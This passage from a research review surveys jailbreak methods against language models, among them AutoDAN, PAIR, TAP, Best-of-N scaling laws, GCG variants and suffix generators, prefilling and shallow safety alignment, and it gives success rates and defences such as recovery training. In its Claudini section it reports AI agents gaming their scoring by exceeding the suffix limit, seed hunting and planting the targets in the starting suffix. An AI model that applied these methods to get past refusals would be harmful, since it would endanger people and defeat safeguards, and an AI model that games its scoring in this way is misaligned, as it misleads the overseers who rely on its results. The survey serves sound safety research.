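The first term rewards tokens that make the affirmative opening likely, and the second rewards tokens that read naturally after the existing text. As in GCG, the algorithm uses a fast gradient estimate to shortlist tokens, then evaluates the shortlist exactly. Both steps take readability into account, because a shortlist based on the attack gradient alone would contain almost no readable tokens. The algorithm samples from the scored shortlist instead of always taking the top token, so the suffixes vary. It repeats the two steps at one position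 until the best candidate stops improving, then moves to the next position.

The sum adapts to how many continuations would read naturally at each point. The numbers in this example are invented, and the attack term is given relative to the first candidate in each pair.

| Text so far | Candidate | Readability term | Attack term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "by" | "using" | −2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
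| "by" | "asking" | −2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| "by inject" | "ing" | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| "by inject" | "or" | −6.0 | 1.5 | −4.5 |

Many words can follow "by", so the attack term determines which one is chosen. After "by inject", almost the only readable choice is "ing", and an attack term of the same size is too small to change that choice.

Zhu and colleagues optimised each AutoDAN suffix on 25 AdvBench behaviours and tested it on 25 others. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 88.0% of the unseen behaviours, compared with 96.4% for GCG. Its suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, lower than the median of 126 for ordinary user prompts, while GCG's averaged about 288,000. With a perplexity filter strict enough to reject one normal prompt in ten, GCG's success rate fell to zero and AutoDAN's did not change. Adding a perplexity penalty to GCG gave it a success rate of only 21.1% with the same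 filter. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to editing a fixed-length text at arbitrary positions, since changing an early word can change the meaning of everything after it.

Suffixes that AutoDAN optimised on a single behaviour worked on 77.6% of unseen behaviours, compared with 44.0% for GCG's. AutoDAN suffixes built on Vicuna also got past GPT-4's refusals in 29.4% of attempts, while GCG's never did. The 29.4% figure comes from keyword matching. When the researchers labelled 200 GPT-4 answers to AutoDAN suffixes by hand, they counted 10.5% as successes, compared with 23.5% under the keyword rule. AutoDAN probably did transfer to GPT-4 better than GCG, but in fewer than 29.4% of attempts.

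The method had to produce much less readable suffixes to work well on Llama-2. With the standard weight of $w = 100$, suffixes optimised on one behaviour worked on 11.3% of unseen ones. A weight of 150 raised this to 35.0%, three times GCG's 11.7% in the same test, but also raised the average perplexity to 769. Liu and colleagues found fluent prompts that worked more often on the same model, so readable jailbreaks of Llama-2 exist, but the left-to-right search was not good enough to find them.

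Although the score has no term for strategy, some of the suffixes resemble tricks that people use. Zhu and colleagues sort their examples into two groups. Some suffixes shift the domain, for instance by placing the request in a fictional city, demanding an answer only in Korean, or turning the task into a question about Python code. Others give many detailed instructions about the form of the answer, such as to quote from a book or follow a template.

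The optimiser arrived at these human tricks without being shown any, which is evidence that they exploit something real in the model. But the examples are a selection, with no count of how many suffixes use each strategy. The readability term could also produce part of the pattern by itself, because phrases like "in a fictional setting" or "by using" are natural ways to continue a request in English. Counting the same strategies in suffixes generated without the attack term would show how much that term adds.

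### Search by conversation and by chance

Other searches do not use the loss and need only black-box access. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presents PAIR, which uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and revises the prompt. The strategies here come from people, who wrote instructions for the attacker describing role play, logical appeals and appeals to authority.

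PAIR can refine a prompt over successive queries, but most of its successes come on the first or second. Chao and colleagues therefore run 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds each. Much of the method's success seems to come from trying many new ideas.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into a method called TAP. In each round the attacker writes several variations of every surviving prompt, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, the procedure HotFlip used on single characters. The branching matters most, since TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% with only one variation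 per prompt, whereas removing the pruning mainly increased the number of queries.

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no feedback to guide its search. A program takes a refused request, flips the case of random letters, shuffles letters inside words and replaces a few characters. It sends the result to the target, and a judge assesses the answer. After a failure, the program returns to the original request and makes new random changes, for up to $N$ attempts.

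### The statistics of repeated attempts

Best-of-N does not use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones, so if one attempt works on request $b$ with probability $q_b$, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-q_b)^N$. The failure rate on a benchmark is the average of this probability over its requests, so it depends on how $q_b$ varies between them.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $q_b = 0.1$ on half the requests in a benchmark and $q_b = 0.001$ on the other half. After 50 attempts the attack has failed on about 48% of requests, nearly all of them from the hard half. After 500 attempts it has failed on about 30%, and after 5,000 on about 0.3%. Earlier studies reported that success follows a power law in the number of attempts $N$. If failures shrank as $N^{-\nu}$ with a fixed exponent $\nu$, every tenfold increase in attempts would divide them by the same factor,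 which does not happen in this example.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the fixed exponent and derives a drifting one from a model borrowed from physics, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier. An answer to request $b$ under random alteration $a$ is unsafe with probability

$$p_{b,a} = \min\big(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\big)$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. The barrier $\alpha_b$ belongs to the request, and each alteration draws a further barrier $\eta_{b,a}$ from an exponential distribution. Five numbers describe how these barriers vary across requests for a given model. Averaging over alterations gives each request an effective barrier $E_b$, with $q_b = e^{-E_b}$, and the failure rate becomes

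$$\text{failure rate}(N) \approx \big\langle \exp(-N e^{-E_b}) \big\rangle_b$$

The effective barriers follow a roughly normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A fixed power law would require requests with a very small $q_b$ to become rarer as a power of $q_b$. Under a normal distribution of barriers they become rarer faster than any power. For large $N$ the local exponent therefore keeps growing, approximately as

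$$\nu(N) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\log\big(N e^{-\mu}\big)$$

Biroli tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 400 AdvBench requests and up to 10,000 alterations of each. The table compares the measured exponent with the one from the fitted model, using the stricter of two judge models.

| Attempts $N$ | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
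| Predicted exponent | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Ten times as many attempts would divide the failures by 1.3 if the exponent were 0.13, and by 4.5 if it were 0.65. The earlier power law, fitted to the first 100 attempts, gives an exponent that never exceeds 0.28 over this range, so a developer who relied on it would underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

Some researchers have also reported that the curve eventually turns exponential. Biroli attributes this to the finite size of benchmarks, and in Biroli's data the change came later with larger sets of requests. The invented example behaves the same way. Once the attack has succeeded on the easy half, the remaining requests all share one value of $q_b$, so failures shrink exponentially.

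Measured success rates depend heavily on the judge. On a smaller Qwen model, Biroli's more lenient judge flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe and the stricter one 0.3%. In a hand-labelled sample, 14% of the answers flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter one. The exponent drifts under both judges, so the evidence against a fixed power law is more reliable than any particular success rate. Most of the experiments added random noise to the token embeddings, which requires white-box access. Biroli tested the character-level changes of ordinary Best-of-N on one model with 100 requests. The law does not apply to GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR, because each of their attempts depends on earlier ones.

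The law's five numbers come from counting successes, so any mechanism that produced the same spread of success rates across requests would fit equally well. A "barrier" here is a property of the counts and need not correspond to any part of the network.

Biroli also examines the internals of one 3-billion-parameter model in separate experiments. A linear probe on the residual stream at the last prompt token predicted fairly well which alterations would work ($R^2 = 0.69$). Shifting the residual stream along the probe's direction raised the success rate, and shifting it the opposite way lowered it. But the direction does not account for how the alterations work, because a shift as large as the natural differences between them changed the logarithm of the success rate by only 0.03, when the correlation implied a change of about 1.03.

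### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of readable jailbreaks. It traces jailbreaks to two features of how developers train models.

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. Under *competing objectives*, a prompt brings these goals into conflict, so that refusing is a poor response by the first two. One such attack asks the model to start its answer with a cheerful affirmative phrase. Instruction training rewards following this harmless-looking instruction, and once the phrase is there, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation in ordinary text. Another attack forbids apologies, disclaimers and the words that usually appear in refusals.

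Wei and colleagues tested two jailbreak techniques on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. Asking for an affirmative opening worked on 7 requests (22%), and asking for "Hello!" instead worked on 2 (6%). Banning refusal phrases worked on 8 (25%), and inverting the rules so that they encouraged apologies worked on none. With so few requests, the first difference could be due to chance, though that is less likely for the second.

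*Mismatched generalisation* concerns inputs that the model can understand but that safety training did not cover, because pretraining uses far more varied text. Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, and asked for answers in the same code. GPT-4 complied with 34% of these requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% and mostly gave unclear answers, because it could not read the code. The attack therefore depends on an ability that safety training did not cover, and Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will have more such abilities.

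*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also predicts from mismatched generalisation that techniques a model resists one at a time should succeed in combination, because the combined prompt lies further from anything in the safety data. The results in *Jailbroken* are mixed. Combining the affirmative opening, the banned phrases and Base64 worked on 56% of requests to GPT-4. If the three attacks succeeded independently, trying them separately would work on about 61%, so the combination adds nothing there. On Claude v1.3 the same calculation gives 48%, but the combination reached 66%, which suggests an extra effect.

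Claude v1.3 also refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, but at least one of the other attacks worked on each of the 32 requests. This fits the idea that safety training protects mainly against the kinds of input it includes. But Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data or weights, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. They showed that the two ideas are good guides for designing attacks, but not that they explain why the attacks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the account a "prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for such failures "insufficiently understood".

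### Applying the two ideas to nonsense suffixes

*Jailbroken* appeared in the same month as GCG and tested no optimised suffixes, so we can only infer whether its ideas extend to them.

Competing objectives only partly explains how a GCG suffix works. GCG and the affirmative-opening attack both aim for an answer that begins with agreement, so the claim that pretraining then favours continuing applies equally to both. The explanation of why the model agrees in the first place does not carry over to GCG. In the affirmative-opening attack, the model follows a readable instruction that it would normally be penalised for ignoring, but most nonsense suffixes contain no recognisable instruction, apart from the occasional readable fragment that Zou and colleagues noticed.

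Mismatched generalisation looks more promising, because safety training can include only a tiny fraction of all possible token strings. That would help to explain why so many suffixes work. But it also predicts success for many strings that fail. The row of exclamation marks from which GCG starts is an unusual thing to append to a request, as are most of the strings the search rejects, yet the model usually still refuses. Unfamiliarity may help a suffix work, but something more specific must separate the strings that work from those that don't.

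One of Biroli's experiments separates these two factors, although it uses embedding noise instead of suffixes. Biroli took random noise patterns and shifted each one slightly towards the direction that the probe associated with success, keeping its size the same. The shifted noise was exactly as probable as the original, and so no more unfamiliar to the model. The success rate under the lenient judge rose from 5.6% to 16.4%, while an equal shift in the opposite direction reduced it to 2.2%. Larger shifts in random directions made almost no difference. Success rates were far lower under the stricter judge but followed the same pattern. At least in this small model, the direction of the noise affected the success rate even when its unfamiliarity was held constant.

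Researchers also have no independent measure of what safety training covers. Perplexity is not a suitable measure, because Zhu and colleagues' suffixes for Vicuna had lower perplexity than ordinary user prompts and still worked. Without such a measure, researchers can attribute any successful attack to a gap in coverage after the fact, and no result could disprove the hypothesis that attacks exploit these gaps. To explain nonsense suffixes, the hypothesis would have to predict which unfamiliar strings weaken refusal, and neither of Wei and colleagues' two ideas does that.

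## Faster variants and attack algorithms written by AI agents

Researchers improved the attacks without knowing which strings weaken refusal or why. Most of the more than 30 published variants of GCG still use the model only to compute losses and gradients. They change the objective, the choice of swaps, the starting suffix or the breadth of the search, or they train a second model to write suffixes. A few start from a theory of the mechanism. For example, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) adds an attention term to the loss, and other variants target the model's internal activations.

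### What the variants change

In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) made three changes to GCG and tested each separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 50 AdvBench requests.

| Change to GCG | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
| New target text | 82% | 955 |
| Several swaps per step | 72% | 418 |
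| Start from a suffix that worked on another request | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

Models sometimes produce the usual opening and then refuse anyway, so Jia and colleagues changed the objective. They added a phrase to the target text, after "Sure", in which the model admits that its output is harmful. This raised the success rate, but the search took almost twice as many steps to reach the harder target.

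*TAO-Attack* reports a much weaker effect. In its tests on the same model, GCG with such an admission succeeded only 55% of the time. It penalises refusals instead. If $x$ is the attacked input, $x^\star$ the target prefix and $r$ a refusal collected from the model beforehand, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(x^\star \mid x) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, x^\star)$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The second term rewards suffixes that make the model less likely to refuse after it has written the target prefix. Once the model's answer does begin with the target prefix, a second stage penalises whatever continuation the model has just written, which pushes the search away from empty answers. A better ranking of swaps raised success from 55% to 65%, and replacing the admission with the refusal penalty raised it to 100%. Because that last step removed one thing and added another, it shows that the penalty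 works better than the admission, but not that the admission is useless.

The choice of swaps is also open to improvement, because GCG discards each gradient after one step. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, keep a running average instead:

$$g \leftarrow \mu g + (1-\mu) g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the newest gradient and $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep. When one suffix has to work on many requests, the method takes the requests in turn, so the average combines information from several of them. After 20 rounds on Vicuna-7B, the average success rate was 48.6%, compared with 38.1% for GCG. However, results varied widely across the five runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 9 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Another limitation is that success was judged with a keyword list. For suffixes tailored to a single request, momentum added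 only about one percentage point.

Starting from a good suffix saves far more time. Jia and colleagues first find a suffix for an easy request, then use it as the starting point for all the others, which reduced the average search from 510 steps to 64. Even if the first suffix takes 1,000 steps to find, that adds only 20 steps per request over 50 requests. The saving suggests that suffixes for different requests have a lot in common, since a few swaps are often enough to adapt one to another.

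Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, broaden the search by dividing GCG's usual 500 steps among several attempts. They run ten searches of 30 steps, then continue the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each. They optimised on 20 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and tested on 200. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

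Part of that gain comes from how they choose which suffixes to continue. The usual criterion, the average loss over all training requests, can favour a suffix that does very well on easy requests but fails on hard ones. Suppose suffix A has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0 on four requests, and suffix B has 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. A has the lower average, but if the model complies whenever the loss is below 1.5, A works on three requests and B on all four. Xiao and colleagues therefore also consider how many requests have a loss below a threshold and how high the worst losses are. Success fell to 55.0% when they used average loss only to choose the final suffix, and to 65.2% when they used it only to decide which suffixes to continue.

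### Generators of suffixes

GCG evaluates hundreds of thousands of suffixes and normally keeps one. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) tried all of them. This raised success against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 77% on 30 AdvBench requests, and the broken requests had an average of more than 12,000 different working suffixes each. The 77% is not comparable with an ordinary success rate because a request counts as broken if any one of about 200,000 candidates works.

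Liao and Sun then trained a language model on pairs of requests and working suffixes. The model writes 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds, and at least one of them worked on 99 of 100 test requests. Liao and Sun also used a single GCG run to optimise one suffix for 25 requests and saved 257 intermediate versions. At least one of these worked on 94 of the same 100 requests. On the requests where each method succeeded, about 30 of the 257 saved suffixes worked, compared with 12 out of 257 from the generator. The generator's main advantage is therefore speed, since it needed seven minutes for the whole test set, while the GCG run took six hours.

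*SALSA* (Rajput et al., 2026) uses a far smaller network, trained on 1,686 GCG suffixes for models from three families. The network writes new suffixes without seeing the request, which takes 0.041 seconds per prompt, compared with 367 seconds for a GCG search. None of the training suffixes came from Llama-2-13B-Chat, but the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to that model with 100 suffixes per request, and on 5% with one.

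Those two figures are closer than they look. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance of success, 25 suffixes would succeed on 72% of requests and 100 on 99%. The measured rates were 73% and 96%. The generator therefore behaves much like Best-of-N jailbreaking, but it draws from better random strings.

Still, a small network could learn to write such suffixes from examples alone, without access to the target model. Unless the network mostly repeats its training data, working suffixes must share patterns in their tokens, even if they look like gibberish to people. Those patterns would not exist if each suffix worked because of a different accident.

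### When the loss falls and the attack still fails

The searches choose suffixes by their loss, although the attacker's goal is to make the model comply. Liao and Sun found that many low-loss suffixes failed and many with a higher loss worked. When a low-loss suffix failed, the loss on the first token of the target prefix was still much higher than on the later tokens.

This can happen because the loss scores each target token as if the model had already written the ones before it. High probabilities on later tokens can then offset a low probability on "Sure", as in this invented example with the four-token target "Sure, here is".

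| Suffix | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of each later token | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.99 | 3.03 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.26 |

GCG selects A over B. But a model that always picks the most likely token will probably begin its answer to A with "Sorry" and go on to refuse. It will begin its answer to B with "Sure" and may comply in slightly different words from the target.

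An attack can also fail even when the answer begins with the target prefix. *TAO-Attack* describes some answers that then turn into a refusal, and others in which the model gives a function a dangerous name but writes harmless code for it.

*TACS* (Xiao, 2026) tracked loss and success rate while optimising one suffix for many requests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The loss fell steadily from the start, but the success rate stayed low for much of the search and then rose in irregular bursts. After about step 350 of 500, the loss kept falling but the success rate rose little or not at all. GJO, a variant of GCG with a looser objective, showed the same pattern.

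Xiao calls this reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a system trained on an imperfect score can learn to raise the score by exploiting its flaws, without getting better at the real task. Here the attack loss is the imperfect score. By always keeping the candidate with the lowest loss, GCG may select suffixes that fit the flaws in the loss and lead nowhere later in the search. Xiao's replacement gives each candidate $a$ the score

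$$E(a) = L_{\text{now}}(a) + \beta L_{\text{first}}(a) - \gamma \Delta(a)$$

and prefers low values. $L_{\text{now}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{first}}$ is the loss on the beginning of the target only, and $\Delta$ uses gradient information to estimate how much the next step could still improve the suffix. A further correction penalises candidates that this score favours much more than a simpler reference score does. With the same 500 steps, the new rule succeeded on 96.0% of requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 61.5% for GJO and 20.5% for GCG.

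These results are stronger evidence for the mismatch than for its cause. When Xiao removed the trajectory-aware term, which is meant to correct short-sighted choices, the success rate was still 80.5%. Most of the improvement over GCG must therefore come from something else, perhaps the extra weight on the first words, which would fit Liao and Sun's finding. The plateau may also be partly due to overfitting. The search lowers the loss on 20 training requests, and if the success curve covers the 200 test requests, late improvements in the loss may not generalise to them.

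When Tan and colleagues attacked Llama-3.2-1B with GCG, 68.7% of its answers contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 39.9% of them harmful. They also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse suffix to escape dead ends. The share of answers without a refusal phrase rose to 73.6%, while the share GPT-4o judged harmful stayed about the same. A study that checked only for refusal phrases would therefore have reported a better attack.

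The same experiments give another reason to doubt their claim that size makes models resist GCG, because the results vary more with the kind of request than a general effect of size should. On AdvBench, Llama-3.2-1B was much less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. But on a second set of requests, which asked for code, the success rates judged by GPT-4o were almost equal for the two models (63.4% and 66.1%), and the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%, three times its AdvBench rate.

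### An agent that designs the search

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers assigned AI agents to improve the search algorithm. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had the code and results of 33 published attack methods and a program that tested new methods under a fixed compute budget. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it, and used the outcome to plan the next one. The agent did not write any jailbreak prompts itself.

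Each algorithm had to find 15 tokens that made a model output a particular sequence of ten tokens, drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contained no request, harmful or otherwise. Random targets have no meaning or pattern for an algorithm to exploit, so they test only how well it lowers the loss. The budget was $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, enough for at most about 300,000 evaluations of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is similar to a standard GCG run.

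The table gives the loss on random targets that the agent had not seen. The values appear to be averages per token. The second row shows the published method that did best on average after automatic tuning of its settings.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, standard settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
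| Best published method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Claude's best method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, a loss of 0.27 means that each target token typically has a probability of about 76%, compared with 0.05% at GCG's loss of 7.62. Claude's method has a large advantage on average, but on Llama-2-7B it did slightly worse than plain GCG, even though the agent had used that model during development.

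The agent depended heavily on earlier work. Its best loss on the Qwen2.5-7B training targets was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 in a separate run that started with only GCG. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. Claude also drew on earlier work in the GCG-only run, because it had internet access and found a published technique that uses a small model to screen candidates.

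Most of the progress came from combining known methods and tuning their settings. Claude's best algorithm merges two versions of a technique that represents each suffix token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, then gradually sharpens the mixture into a single token. It also uses a published method for rescaling gradients inside the network, and the agent tested 46 variants of the algorithm's settings. GBDA and PEZ, which also search with continuous quantities, had almost completely failed in GCG's original tests. The success of Claude's algorithm suggests that they failed because of their details rather than the general approach.

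New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as randomly changing some tokens. The researchers suspect that this was partly due to their set-up, in which the agent had to run a full attack to test each idea.

The agents also found flaws in the way they were scored. In one run, after Claude ran out of legitimate improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, looked for lucky random seeds and started new searches from earlier solutions. These tricks lowered the training loss but did not help on new targets. GPT-5.5 noticed that the ten target tokens fit within a 15-token input and put them in the starting suffix. This achieved a loss of 0.04 on new targets without improving the search algorithm, so the researchers excluded it from the main comparison.

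*Claudini* also reports that agent-written algorithms outperformed existing ones against models that developers had built or trained specifically for safety.

### Random targets and general steerability

Success on random targets suggests that part of the vulnerability may not be specific to refusal. Safety training does not teach a model to avoid producing ten arbitrary tokens. If a search can find a short input that makes the model produce them, it may be able to steer the model towards many outputs, including "Sure, here is". On this view, refusal is a learned tendency like any other, and an attacker who controls 20 tokens of the input can often override it.

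Some of this steerability is normal behaviour. The researchers note that an instruction to repeat the target would solve their task, and GPT-5.5's shortcut relied on something similar. Any model that follows instructions or copies text must therefore have inputs that make it produce randomly chosen outputs. *Claudini* measures how well an algorithm can find such inputs, and Claude's low losses are not by themselves evidence of a defect in the model being attacked.

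Forcing a model to produce random text is also much harder than forcing an affirmative opening. Plain GCG made little progress towards random targets on Qwen2.5-7B, but Eddoubi and colleagues found that it jailbroke the same model on 45% of AdvBench requests. "Sure, here is" is an ordinary way to begin an answer, and safety training has only made it unlikely after certain requests. Reversing that effect is easier than making a random sequence likely.

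The available figures don't show that models that are easier to steer towards random text are also easier to jailbreak, though they should be if general steerability were the whole explanation. GCG reached a much lower loss on Llama-2-7B than on Qwen2.5-7B, but Eddoubi and colleagues reported similar jailbreak success rates for the two, at 40% and 45%. The comparison is rough because the vocabularies differ in size, and two models are too few to show a trend.

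Steerability also doesn't explain why one suffix works on many requests, or why the model gives a full harmful answer when the search optimised only its first words. It could at most explain how the attack produces those first words. One could test this by running GCG on harmless prompts, with target openings that are initially as improbable as "Sure, here is" is after a harmful request. If the harmless prompts took as many steps as the harmful requests, forcing the opening would require no special weakness in refusal. If the harmful requests took far fewer steps, refusal would be unusually easy to override.

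## Safety training concentrated in the first words of the answer

GCG's loss covers only the opening of an answer, yet the model often goes on to write the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply and barely changes those of later ones. They call this shallow safety alignment. If a model starts its reply without the usual refusal, its safety training would then do little to stop it from continuing.

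### Measuring the change token by token

Qi and colleagues compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 answer each one. They then ran the same answers through both models of a pair and measured, at each position $k$, how much the next-token probabilities differed. Their measure was the KL divergence:

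$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero where the two models agree. For both pairs, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

The table below extends the invented example from the background section to show how such a pattern would affect an attack. To keep the example small, everything after the fourth token is a single choice between giving the harmful answer and refusing.

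| Part of the answer | Base model | Safety-trained model | Safety-trained model with a suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| "," | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "here" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "is" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmful answer follows | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All of the above | 0.18 | 0.0006 | 0.29 |

If all the alternatives at each position are counted as one, the divergence between the first two columns is 0.35 at "Sure", zero at the next three tokens and 0.02 at the end. Safety training has made the full harmful answer about 300 times less likely, almost entirely by lowering the probability of "Sure". A suffix that restores that probability undoes the protection without changing the probability of any later token. If real models are like this, the target prefix is a good objective because it covers the part of the answer that refusal depends on.

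### Writing the opening for the model

Prefilling tests this without a suffix. The attacker writes the first words of the answer, and the model continues from there. This is possible with any open-weight model and with some commercial interfaces. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40. The rate levels off well below 100%, so either the model keeps some resistance later in the answer or many of the continuations were not harmful enough to count, since the judge counted only the highest of five harm scores.

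The reverse experiment makes a base model begin its answer with a refusal. The Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from refusals in their training data how to continue one, so safety training could make a model look safe just by making such openings likely. The chat models do rely on a few stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

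A third test used fine-tuning. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a loss that strongly penalised changes to the first five answer tokens and weakly penalised later changes, the rate rose to only 4.6%. Limiting changes to those first tokens was enough to preserve most refusals, at least against attackers who can't choose their own loss.

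Random sampling can also keep a model from opening with a refusal. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, sampled ten answers per prompt from seven open models at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts that a model refused when it always chose the most likely token, depending on the model, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent answer rather than a refusal.

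### Why training would stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary safety training pushes the model to change more than the first words of its answers. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has generated itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

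*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument about gradients. Training on a refusal lowers $-\log p$ for each of its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient with respect to the token's score has size $1-p$. A base model rarely opens with a refusal, so $p$ might be 0.01 for the first token, which makes the gradient's size 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, the base model can already continue it, so $p$ might be 0.99 for a later token, which makes the size only 0.01.

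Their theorem assumes that the later probabilities approach 1. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at roughly 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why later tokens receive less training, but not why they receive almost none. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to concentrated gradients, along with a training signal that decays over the answer.

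### Teaching a model to recover

If shallow training is what makes these attacks work, deeper training should weaken them. Qi and colleagues built examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. Each combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

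with $\alpha = 0.2$. The second term trains the model to keep its original answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Only 256 harmful requests were needed. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
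| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, and general usefulness barely changed. This is some of the best evidence on the origin of the vulnerability. But the training almost eliminated the success of prefilling attacks, while GCG kept between 29% and 50% of its former success. If a GCG suffix only forced the opening words, the two attacks should have declined about equally. Unlike a prefilled opening, a suffix can be optimised, and it may also make a later refusal less likely.

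Lyu and colleagues tested whether the benefit came only from extra safety training. When they trained the same chat model further on ordinary refusals, prefilling 25 tokens still worked 75.3% of the time. After training on recovery examples, it worked 3.8% of the time, so the harmful openings in those examples matter.

The same work also shows that a model can be made to give a harmful answer after it has begun to refuse. Lyu and colleagues let a model begin a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and had the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. Training Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings reduced the rate to between 18% and 34%, depending on the length of the passage, and training it on insertions reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%. A model seems to continue whatever it has most recently begun, and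 the start of the answer is just the easiest place for an attacker to intervene.

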